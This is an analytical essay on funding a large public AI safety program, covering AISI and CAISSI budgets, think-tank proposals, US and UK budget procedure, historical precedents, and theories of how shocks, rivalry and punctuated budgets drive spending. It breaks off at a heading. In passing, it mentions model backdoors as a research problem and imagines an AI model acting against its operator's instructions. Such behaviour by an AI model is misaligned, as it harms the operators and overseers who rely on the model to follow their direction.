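# What Political Conditions Could Make a Large Public AI Safety Program Fundable

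## What would be funded, and what governments spend now

AI safety is research and engineering to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. The companies that build AI do much of this work. Governments entered the field in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to examine the most capable models, known as frontier models.

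Both institutes still exist under new names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, in the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); documents from 2025 and most of 2026 call it CAISI. Each has a budget of less than $100 million a year. A large public AI safety program, meaning government-funded research, testing and engineering at about $1 billion a year or more, would have at least ten times the budget of either.

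Some people think a shock, such as a serious accident, would make it possible to fund a large public AI safety program. Others think only competition with a rival country brings large sums, and still others expect more from steady yearly growth than from a sudden jump. All of them need to explain what the money would buy, how far current budgets fall short, and who has the power to increase those budgets.

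### What the money would buy

Most proposals combine testing, alignment research and standards. Testing, or evaluation, checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model reliably do what its makers intend. Standards set out how companies and agencies should test, secure and deploy models. All of this work needs specialist staff, whom AI companies also want to hire. Some of it also needs secure computers, because a tester who examines a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) must hold a copy of them, and anyone who stole that copy would have the model.

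The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the cost of a modest version. It calculated the staff and equipment needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives to the American center. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year. Testing new models and tracking progress abroad would cost $13.7 million, sharing the findings and working with industry and international standards bodies $10.2 million, and bringing expert researchers into government $3.5 million. Management, contracts and computing would bring the total to $84 million. A smaller center that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million.

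The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, wants something larger. Its paper *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a "CAISI+" that would test models, conduct its own research on alignment and control, and warn the president directly of severe threats. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secured against theft by a hostile state's intelligence service. FAS cites an estimate that the facility would need 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. FAS estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

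Even if setup and a full year's operation fell in the same year, the top of that range would be $430 million. The best-known proposal above a billion dollars comes from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another Washington think tank. FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) sets out five functions:

- bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
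- build government data centers with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in those centers;
- give outside scientists large models to study;
- provide a platform on which the government can train models for its own use.

Hammond puts the cost of his plan at "several billion dollars" but gives no breakdown. It would cost more than the smaller plans mainly because of computing. Testers need enough processors to run a finished model, whereas Hammond wants the government to train models more powerful than companies can profitably build, so that officials learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. Critics of fast AI development would be unlikely to call that a safety program, and Hammond concedes that it might produce a dangerous superintelligence by accident. Part of the plan also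 depends on legal powers over companies, which funding cannot provide.

Other proposals are international. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" want several countries to share the cost of computers and researchers, as European governments do for the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A much smaller joint effort already exists. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that began in 2025 and pays researchers in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science between £50,000 and £1 million each for work on alignment. British, Canadian and Australian public bodies support it, along with charities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

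None of these plans itemizes a safety program costing a billion dollars a year. The detailed budgets reach only the low hundreds of millions. There is some reason to think the field could absorb more, since IFP describes detecting hidden backdoors in models as an open research problem that could take on many more staff before returns diminished. But a billion-dollar program would have to add either large-scale computing or far more alignment research than any of these budgets includes, and its supporters would have to specify which of the two they meant.

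### Present spending

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year as of November 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP counts about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that covered only 2025 and 2026. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but Congress has not yet provided it.

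DSIT, the UK science department that includes AISI, lists £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. Under this plan, AISI's funding falls by about 9 percent and then loses a little more value to inflation each year. The usual figure of £66 million per financial year, which AISI gives on its website, is therefore a little out of date. The Alignment Project's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and AISI thinks it unlikely that it will run a similar program in 2026.

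| Body or fund | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million | per year | ABC News |
| AISI (Britain) | £66 million | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| AISI (Britain) | £60 million (about $80 million) | per year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| Alignment Project (international) | over £27 million (about $36 million), partly private money | first round, in total | AISI |

The dollar figures assume $1.33 to the pound. Other public bodies also pay for some AI safety research, so these lines do not add up to the two governments' total spending on it.

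Britain's lead looks even larger relative to the size of the two countries. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its center the same share of the government budget as Britain does. That seems high. The equivalent is about $350 million based on all public spending in Britain and all federal spending in the United States, or a little over $600 million based on the size of the two economies. By any of these measures, the American center would need at least 30 times its present budget to match Britain proportionally, but still less than $1 billion a year.

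The US government has committed larger sums to AI for purposes other than safety. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to boost the use of AI in publicly backed research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), although overall federal science funding was due to fall in 2027.

### What past programs cost

Advocates of a large program often cite the Manhattan Project, a wartime effort, and Apollo, a product of Cold War rivalry. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is a less dramatic precedent but probably closer in size.

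Published conversions of these costs into today's money disagree, sometimes by a factor of two. The table below converts what the government spent at the time into 2025 dollars, using the rise in US consumer prices since the year of peak spending (1944 for the bomb and 1966 for Apollo). The usual total for the genome project is already in 1991 dollars, so its conversion starts from that year. The last column shows each program's cost as a share of total US GDP over the same years.

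| Program | Original cost | In 2025 dollars | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $1.9 billion | about $35 billion | 0.2% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion | about $255 billion | 0.2% |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | about $6.4 billion | 0.003% |
| A program of $1 billion a year today | – | $1 billion a year | 0.003% |
| CAISSI today | – | $10 million a year | 0.00003% |

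FAI gives the Manhattan Project's cost as $24 billion in 2023 dollars and does not state its method. The choice of price index probably accounts for most of the gap, because consumer prices have risen faster since the 1940s than prices across the whole economy. Estimates for Apollo also differ in which expenses they include. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service used a narrower list of expenses and an economy-wide index to reach $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society counted more of the program, used NASA's index of aerospace costs, and reached $257 billion in 2020 dollars.

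Measuring the precedents as shares of GDP avoids the need for a price index and shows how widely they differ in size. Two-tenths of a percent of American GDP is now about $60 billion a year, and nobody has proposed an AI safety program that large. The smallest program that would count as large, at $1 billion a year, would take about 0.003 percent. That is roughly the genome project's share, so a program of this size has a precedent in ordinary civilian science. AISI already receives about 0.002 percent of British GDP, which is not far below that share.

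### How a government finds the money

In the United States, Congress normally has to pass two laws to fund a program. An authorization law permits the program and suggests a budget but supplies no money. An appropriation law supplies the money, and Congress is supposed to pass twelve of these every year, each for a group of agencies. The two amounts can differ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the American center from 2027 to 2032. The bill would not itself raise the center's appropriation, which was up to $10 million at the time.

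That last figure is a maximum, and NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, could lawfully have given it less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's explanatory statement on fiscal 2026 spending for commerce, justice and science, under which NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, of which "up to" $10 million may go to the center. The same bill shows how little a president's budget request binds Congress. The White House had sought cuts of 24 to 57 percent at the science agencies, and Congress rejected most of them by large majorities in both chambers.

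When Congress misses its deadline for the annual spending bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies funded at their existing level. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the resolution in force in early December 2026 would expire on December 11 with the annual bills still unfinished, and that Senator Mike Rounds expected another to last until February or March. A simple extension would leave CAISSI at $10 million, whatever the president had requested. Lawmakers can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a resolution. The White House had asked for several, including money for missile defense and for fighting wildfires.

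Congress can also pass an emergency supplemental, an extra appropriation outside the yearly cycle, typically for a war, a natural disaster or an epidemic. Money that Congress designates as emergency spending is generally exempt from the limits on the regular budget. This makes a supplemental the quickest way to get a very large sum, but somebody has to persuade Congress that there is an emergency. FAS mentions a supplemental as a possible source of its center's first funds.

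The executive branch can move some money without a new law. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP considers roughly 70 percent of it flexible. IFP also points to a Commerce Department reserve fund, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and to fees from other agencies that want models tested. But the fiscal 2026 act limits reallocation by requiring the department to get the appropriations committees' approval before it takes money from any program that Congress listed by name. Reallocation might well pay for IFP's $84 million center, but not for a program of $1 billion a year, which would consume nearly the whole NIST account and close most of the agency's laboratories.

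Funding takes fewer steps in Britain. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years, the department divides it up, and Parliament, where the government normally has a majority, approves the spending. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* announces £58.5 billion for the science department's research between 2026/27 and 2029/30, of which AISI gets £240 million, or 0.4 percent. The department's total research budget will grow faster than inflation over those years, while AISI's stays flat.

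Such a settlement protects a small institute from the yearly uncertainty that its American counterpart faces, but it also makes a sudden increase less likely before the next review. Ministers can still add money between reviews. The department's papers to the UK Parliament on changes to its 2025/26 budget include an additional £141 million to invest in the satellite company Eutelsat, more than AISI will receive in two years. The Treasury could double AISI's budget in the same way if ministers wanted. A budget equivalent to a billion dollars a year would be more than twelve times the present one and would probably require a new spending review.

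### A goal that anyone can check

Legislators who vote on a program's funding will want to know what the last payment achieved. This is easier to answer when the program has a goal that outsiders can check. Legislators can see for themselves, for example, whether astronauts have reached the moon. A definite goal also lets engineers estimate the total cost and assures a reluctant treasury that the spending will end.

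*The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026), written for FAS after a meeting on ambitious science programs, identifies three things the successful ones had in common: a goal that anyone can define, a believable path to it, and an organization that can make decisions and survive setbacks. The path need not be complete at the start. When the genome project began, no method could sequence DNA fast or cheaply enough, so its leaders first paid for better methods. The Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate a whole human brain on a computer, also had a clear goal, but critics said from the outset that the necessary technology was far off. It ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without producing the simulation.

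This evidence is thin. It consists of a few famous cases picked with hindsight, and it concerns whether programs succeed more than whether they get funded. The Human Brain Project is perhaps the most informative case on funding, since it had a clear goal and a billion euros even though many scientists doubted the goal could be reached. A clear goal also does not guarantee agreement. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, biologists were at first divided over whether the human genome was worth sequencing. Inside Science's *What Makes a Modern 'Moonshot' Successful?* (2019) credits massive public support and government funding with making up for what Apollo lacked in infrastructure and science. On that reading, Apollo's goal was achievable because the program had already been funded.

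AI safety does badly on the first of Mohsin's tests. The obvious goal is to avoid a catastrophe, but a year without one proves little, because there might have been none anyway. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* explains that judging whether any moonshot benefited society means comparing the world with an imagined one in which the program never existed. People could see that the Apollo landing had succeeded and leave that question to historians. A safety program has no equally visible achievement, so it can be judged only by comparison with an imagined world.

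Researchers have no agreed test for whether alignment has been solved, that is, whether a system more capable than its examiners will go on behaving as intended, and the systems change every few months. AISI frames its own alignment research as a matter of degree, asking how reliably models behave as intended and how to improve that. The economist Richard Nelson saw a similar difficulty in 1977, when many people asked why a country that could reach the moon could not end poverty in its cities. *The moon and the ghetto, revisited* (Korum, Canning and Bason, 2026) recounts his warning that Apollo's combination of big budgets, clear technical goals and engineering discipline does not transfer easily to social problems. AI safety is partly a technical problem, which helps, but Nelson's warning applies to the parts that depend on which systems companies choose to release and how people use them.

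The lack of a defined goal already affects the budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put the American center into law, called $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it and admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the center needs.

The comparison with the genome project does not favor CAISSI on organization either. The genome project lost its first director in 1992, waited almost a year for the next, and kept going under a revised five-year plan. CAISSI's director lasted only days in April 2026, and the successor lasted a few months. The center still has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have less to judge it by than they did a year ago.

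Some parts of a safety program have goals that anyone could check. Engineers can build the secure facility that FAS describes, and hired attackers can try to break into it. Congress could require the center to test every frontier model before its release and count how many went untested. Legislators could cite this kind of progress at each renewal, although a center could meet every target and still overlook a dangerous model. To add outside judgment, FAS proposes a five-year authorization with milestones, a review by Congress's auditors after three years, and a National Academies study of the quality of the technical work.

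## The view that a shock opens the way

If nothing interrupts the usual process, the American and British centers will get about as much money next year as they did this year. People who expect a shock to change their funding can draw on forty years of research into why governments neglect a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon began this work with a study of how issues reach Congress. Thomas Birkland later examined how disasters affect politics. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy tends to change in jumps, and tested their explanation on government budgets.

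### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) reports the results of his interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy in Washington. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) traces the book's approach to the "garbage can model", an earlier theory of organizations. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers move around separately, and a decision happens when some of them meet, rather than when people start with a problem and look for the best solution.

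Kingdon saw three such streams in American government. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want the government to address. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that officials learn of these conditions from statistics, evaluations of existing programs and sudden events. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks may work on for years while nobody in power is listening. The politics stream covers who holds office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials believe the public mood is. It can change without a disaster. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* gives the example of the American tax cuts of 2017, which followed an election that left one party in control of Congress and the White House.

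Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when a problem, a proposal and a favorable political mood coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity. The proposal usually has to exist before the window opens because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can develop options from scratch. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley 2022) quotes a policy analyst who told Kingdon that advocates are like surfers waiting for a big wave, who will miss it if they are not ready to paddle when it comes.

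Somebody also has to connect the proposal to the problem. Kingdon called people who do this "policy entrepreneurs", and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* describes them as energetic actors who work in and around government to promote new policies. They might be legislators, officials, academics or lobbyists. Before a window opens, they spend years getting others used to their idea. After a disaster, they argue that adopting their proposal earlier would have prevented it or reduced the harm.

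Commons Library's *Resources Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close. The crisis may pass. Officials may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have fixed the problem. Advocates may stop because they think they are making no progress. An important supporter may leave office. Or everyone may agree that the government should act, but no single proposal emerges for them to support. Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows close before anyone uses them.

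*From Sputnik to the Moon* (Wolfensberger, 2007) summarizes Kingdon's view that a crisis rarely makes an issue prominent unless something else accompanies it. The crisis may confirm an existing worry, give early warning of a wider problem that officials then look for, or closely follow similar events. American interest in energy policy rose after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 but had faded by the time President Carter tried to sell an energy program. It returned in 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut off oil and drivers waited in long lines for gasoline. Similarly, the transportation experts Kingdon interviewed over several years mentioned plane crashes only in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within months of each other.

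This account is perhaps too easy to apply, because once a government has created a program, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political mood that preceded it. Cairney sees the flexible metaphor of streams and windows as a weakness, and complains that most scholars who use it describe it superficially. Kingdon's theory is more useful for what it rules out, since it implies that a disaster should produce little lasting change if no proposal is ready.

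### Which disasters change policy

Birkland put Kingdon's idea into a form that researchers could test. Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland limited it to crises and disasters. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time, because insiders who hear of a failure first have a chance to contain it.

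Birkland measured the size of each event by deaths or property damage, estimated how many people it might affect, and looked for a rise in attention over the following two years. The book covered earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which had quite different effects.

One difference was whether anyone had organized in advance. An established group of engineers and earth scientists came to congressional hearings on earthquakes with proposals for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and after a hurricane Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Oil spills had advocates on both sides. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. They had good reason to avoid the subject,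 since television had shown the country birds and sea mammals covered in oil. The disaster ended years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Advocates still need people to agree on what went wrong. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and partly melted. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much more willing to testify about it than the oil companies were after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. It presented the accident to Congress as a success, saying that the plant's layers of backup systems had worked.

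School shootings do obvious and terrible harm, but people disagree about why they happen. After the Columbine High School shooting of 1999, Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that explanations in the press and in Congress included video games, lax parenting, easy access to guns, and a lack of money for prevention programs. DeLeo and colleagues add that on an issue this divisive, each side may flood the debate with its own account to leave less room for the others.

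Even when people agree on a cause, there may be no ready remedy, or none that the legislature can adopt. The American federal government does not run schools, and the Constitution makes it hard for Congress to restrict entertainment. The laws that followed the school shootings dealt mainly with criminal penalties and money for school security, which Congress could legislate on. They reflected only a small part of the debate.

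The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the strongest evidence that a shock can bring very large sums. Congress passed a $40 billion emergency appropriation three days later, and within seven weeks it passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of investigation. Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of the act's provisions for years. The new rules on aviation security also drew mainly on old ideas, and experts had long known that attackers might rush a cockpit. The commission that investigated the attacks did not exist until more than a year after them. By the time it reported in 2004, the government had already spent the money and Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security. Birkland considers it debatable whether the discussion settled on what mattered most.

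DeLeo and colleagues make a similar point about disasters in general. Many of the laws passed after disasters put more money into existing institutions without examining closely whether they work. They also cite research that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows tend to open as a government accumulates experience of the same problem. Disease outbreaks are a slower kind of harm, which officials usually learn of from case numbers that rise over weeks or months. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, despite its effect on Congress and the press.

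### The objection from hindsight

Skeptics can object that this reasoning is circular. If scholars call an event "focusing" only after policy has changed, then focusing events will always seem to change policy, and the label won't help predict what the next disaster will do. Popular writers on crises often make this mistake by starting from a famous program and looking back for the shock that came before it, while ignoring similar shocks that produced nothing.

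Birkland accepts much of the objection and calls the theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning it explains events only after they happen. This is why his definition includes the word "potential". An observer can check on the day of an earthquake whether it was sudden, rare, harmful and widely known. The theory is not circular, because it could fail a test. Researchers can list every event that meets the definition, including those that changed nothing, and check whether the deadlier or more widespread ones drew more attention.

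The reply defends the research more than it helps a forecaster, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention a particular disaster will get. The two-year period is also a choice, and it will miss some slow effects. Birkland (2019) also dropped the original theory's claim that an event clarifies its own cause. He now thinks that an event often starts a wider argument, and that one can safely predict no more than a burst of competing explanations and proposals, only a few of which will get far. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes the whole concept as underdeveloped, because few researchers study how these events work.

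Birkland's original study is also limited as a guide to budgets because it measured changes in attention, and a hearing costs almost nothing. Finding out whether public spending also moves in jumps requires spending data.

### Why change comes in jumps

Baumgartner and Jones set out their theory of punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the name from paleontologists who held that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. They start from the premise that a legislature can seriously debate only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the industry or profession most affected.

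Such a group may become what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a monopoly controls how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Its members share a favorable picture of their subject, or policy image, and handle complaints with minor adjustments. Budgets follow the same pattern. Legislators have no time to reconsider every program each year, so they start from last year's figure and add or subtract a little. This is negative feedback, in which small corrections keep a system close to where it was.

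Nuclear power in the United States had a monopoly of this kind after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the technology, a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it, and its image was of cheap, abundant and safe energy. Opponents who could not win in that committee took their case elsewhere, a tactic Baumgartner and Jones call changing the venue. As more people came to see nuclear power as risky, more congressional committees took an interest. Their hearings gave critics a platform, which worsened its image and drew in still more institutions. This positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely, explains how policy can change quickly even if nothing has suddenly become more dangerous.

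Baumgartner and Jones found that the monopoly had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people still believe ended the growth of American nuclear power. This timing counts against the simplest version of the shock view. In their theory, a disaster can still start positive feedback or speed it up, but so can a court ruling, an election or a persistent campaign.

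It also explains why the change is often so large. A government that ignores a growing problem for ten years falls further behind each year. When the problem finally gets attention, a small adjustment no longer seems enough, and the government has to make up for years of delay at once.

### Testing the theory on budgets

Budgets are a good test because governments publish them every year in the same units. If officials weighed all the news about each program and adjusted its funding in proportion, yearly budget changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because the news would consist of many small, largely unrelated items. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, there should be more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve predicts, and fewer moderate ones.

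Researchers divide a government's budget into categories, such as transportation or science, adjust for inflation, and calculate each category's percentage change from one year to the next. A single category has too few years to show a pattern, so they pool the changes from all categories and years and measure the shape of the resulting distribution.

The usual measure is kurtosis, which shows how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from extreme values. If x is each year's percentage change and m is the average change, then

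kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − m)²]²

Raising the distances to the fourth power gives much more weight to values far from the average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, however wide or narrow it is.

Take a program whose budget grows by 3 percent in nineteen years out of twenty and by 60 percent in the other.

| | Each of the 19 ordinary years | The year of the jump | Average over 20 years |
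|---|---|---|---|
| Change (%) | 3 | 60 | 5.85 |
| Distance from the average | −2.85 | 54.15 | 0 |
| Distance squared | 8.12 | 2,932 | 154.3 |
| Distance to the fourth power | 66 | 8,597,929 | 429,959 |

Dividing 429,959 by the square of 154.3 gives a kurtosis of about 18, six times that of a normal distribution. A program that alternated between rises of 1 percent and 11 percent would have almost the same average growth but a kurtosis of only 1.

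In this example, the kurtosis would still be 18 if the 60 percent rise were a 600 percent rise or a 60 percent cut, because with one unusual year in twenty, only the rarity of that year affects the result. Real budgets are less tidy, but a high kurtosis still does not show how large the jumps were or whether they were increases.

Ordinary kurtosis is also unstable, since one extreme year can determine the result. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which depends less on the most extreme value and is about 0.12 for a normal distribution. Workman and Thomas (2024) consider it reliable for the small samples that policy researchers usually have, and useful for comparing institutions. They also report much recent debate about whether it captures what the theory means by a punctuation.

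*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) was the broadest early test. It used national budget records from the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, along with some state and local records. None of the sets of budget changes looked like a normal distribution. Presidential and parliamentary systems both showed many tiny changes and a few very large ones. This pattern was weaker in local government, and in most countries it was stronger for increases than for cuts.

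Jones and colleagues went further and proposed that budget changes follow a power function, in which a change becomes rarer by a fixed factor each time its size doubles. If that factor were four, a rise of more than 60 percent would be a quarter as common as a rise of more than 30 percent. On a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the larger rise would be over a million times rarer than the smaller one. Under a power function, then, very large increases are unusual, but a budget official might still see one in a career.

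That claim to have found a law now looks too strong. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), co-written by two of the original researchers, warns that the usual graph for detecting a power function can mislead. A power function forms a straight line on logarithmic scales, but other distributions with many extreme values can look nearly straight too. The warning concerns the exact formula and gives no reason to return to the bell curve.

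Institutions seem to affect how uneven the changes are. Baumgartner et al. (2009) compared stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found higher kurtosis in institutions where decisions require more time and agreement. Passing a budget, for example, requires more people to agree than introducing a bill does. Such obstacles hold back small changes, and when pressure overcomes them the change tends to be large. In the United States, a new program needs the agreement of two chambers and usually the president, so on this theory the same system produces both years of neglect and a sudden increase.

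These studies show that budgets sometimes jump, which many critics of the shock view would not expect, but they do not show that shocks cause the jumps. They pool thousands of budget changes without tracking the events that preceded them, and some of the biggest changes may be bookkeeping, as when a government moves an office from one budget category to another. Birkland's research does follow events, but it mainly measures attention rather than money. The evidence linking shocks to budget jumps therefore comes from individual cases such as September 11.

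Percentages can also mislead. If Congress gave the American center the $84 million that IFP recommends, its budget would rise by 740 percent, an increase that would count as an extreme punctuation in any of these datasets. The new budget would still be less than a tenth of $1 billion.

### What the theory predicts for AI safety

This theory predicts budgets like the present ones. AI safety funding should stay nearly flat for years, even while specialists grow more worried, and any large increase should come suddenly. An AI disaster would be most likely to trigger such an increase if it were sudden, visibly harmed people the public could identify, and became known to everyone at once. Harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or job losses, would reach officials as statistics and probably move them more slowly. A dangerous failure inside an AI company might have little effect at first,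 because the company would know about it before the public did and could decide how to describe it.

Some of the other conditions already exist. AI safety has organized advocates with written proposals, so it is better placed than hurricane protection was. But if a shock came tomorrow, Congress would find it much easier to fund the center that IFP or FAS has described than a billion-dollar program that nobody has itemized. Advocates who want the larger sum would need to itemize it before the shock, because they probably won't have time afterward.

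People might also disagree about what caused an AI disaster. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network, some people would blame the model's developer, and others would blame the criminals, the hospital's poor security or the absence of regulation. Each explanation supports a different remedy, and several of those remedies would involve funding police or cybersecurity agencies. The case for funding alignment research would be stronger if a model had clearly acted against its operator's instructions. Even then, a developer whose safeguards had limited the damage could argue, as the nuclear industry has, that the system had worked.

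The bill to put the American center into law went through the House Science Committee, which handles research and standards. Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests that a large funding increase would become more likely, even before any disaster, if committees responsible for defense, intelligence or homeland security began to compete for jurisdiction over AI and officials started to describe it mainly as a danger to the public.

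The theory cannot predict when this will happen. Knowing that a typical program's budget jumps once in twenty years would not identify the year, and a new field like AI safety may not be typical. As the worked example shows, the size of an increase also cannot be calculated from the kurtosis of past budgets. It is not even certain that funding would rise. Greater fear of nuclear power led to a new regulator and fewer reactors, and a frightened Congress might likewise restrict AI companies without paying for much research. It might also cut the testing center's budget if the center had examined the model responsible and found nothing wrong.

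Birkland's definition also leaves out who caused the shock. Wolfensberger treats Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as a focusing event. But he has no doubt that the United States would have responded differently if an ally such as Britain had launched it.

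## The view that only a rival brings large sums

Wolfensberger believes Congress would have treated a British satellite differently, even though it would have been as new and as sudden as the Soviet one. If so, the shock cannot fully explain what followed. Some people go further and argue that governments spend very large sums on science only when they fear an enemy will get ahead of them.

The cost of past programs is the best evidence for this view. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The United States built the bomb because it feared Germany would build one first, and it went to the moon to beat the Soviet Union. It was not competing with an enemy country when it funded the Human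 Genome Project, which cost an average of 0.003 percent of GDP a year.

Two programs are too few to establish a rule, so the argument also needs a reason why a rival would matter this much. Political scientists have offered two such reasons.

### Turning a problem into a threat

In wartime, governments accept costs and shortcuts that they would refuse in peacetime. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how other issues come to get the same treatment, a process they call securitization. A speaker, usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of the state or of something else people value. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take steps that people would not otherwise tolerate. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, refers to "urgent and exceptional measures". For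 a budget, this might mean a secret program or an emergency appropriation.

In this theory, exceptional measures depend on whether the audience agrees that a problem is a threat, rather than on how dangerous it really is. Even an imaginary threat can bring exceptional measures if the audience believes in it, and a real danger gets ordinary treatment if nobody has persuaded them. Many AI safety advocates would say that AI is a real danger that still gets ordinary treatment for this reason.

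This makes the theory hard to test. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, notes that scholars have no agreed way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. Some look for a change in policy, but the theory is supposed to explain such changes, so they can't also serve as evidence of acceptance. The review also reports disagreement over who the audience is. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won Parliament's approval. For a science program in the United States, Congress is the audience that ultimately matters, and it may vote for something most voters would not have chosen.

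Securitization doesn't require a foreign enemy. Researchers have applied the idea to migration and the environment, and a leader could in principle securitize an epidemic or an AI system that nobody controls. The theory therefore supports the claim that large sums require a threat, but not that the threat must be a rival.

### Threats from abroad and quarrels at home

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, gives a reason for the stronger claim. According to Georgia Tech's summary of his book *The Politics of Innovation*, he explains why some countries are better than others at science and technology by "creative insecurity": countries innovate more when the threats they face from abroad outweigh their conflicts at home.

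Taylor starts from the fact that new technology makes some people poorer or less powerful. A coal region loses when a government pays for solar research, for instance, and its representatives can vote against the money. In a country with deep economic, ethnic, regional or cultural divisions, these fights are frequent, and those who stand to lose from the technology often win. A serious foreign threat gives them more to fear from blocking innovation, because a country in danger needs weapons and other strategic goods. It must either make these goods itself or export enough to pay for importing them, and both require good technology.

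In slides for a talk on the book, Taylor (2018) compares countries' innovation rates between 1975 and 1995 with the military threats they faced, which ranged from no military action to war. Countries under greater threat tended to innovate more, but the relationship is fairly weak. None of the correlations he plots is above 0.35, which would account for only about an eighth of the variation between countries. Causation could also run the other way if countries with advanced technology get into more military disputes.

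His theory concerns whole countries over decades, so it is a poor guide to the timing of any one program. The Soviet Union threatened the United States throughout the 1960s, yet NASA's budget rose more than fivefold and then fell by a quarter. Explaining these changes requires looking more closely at what officials knew and when they paid.

### The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

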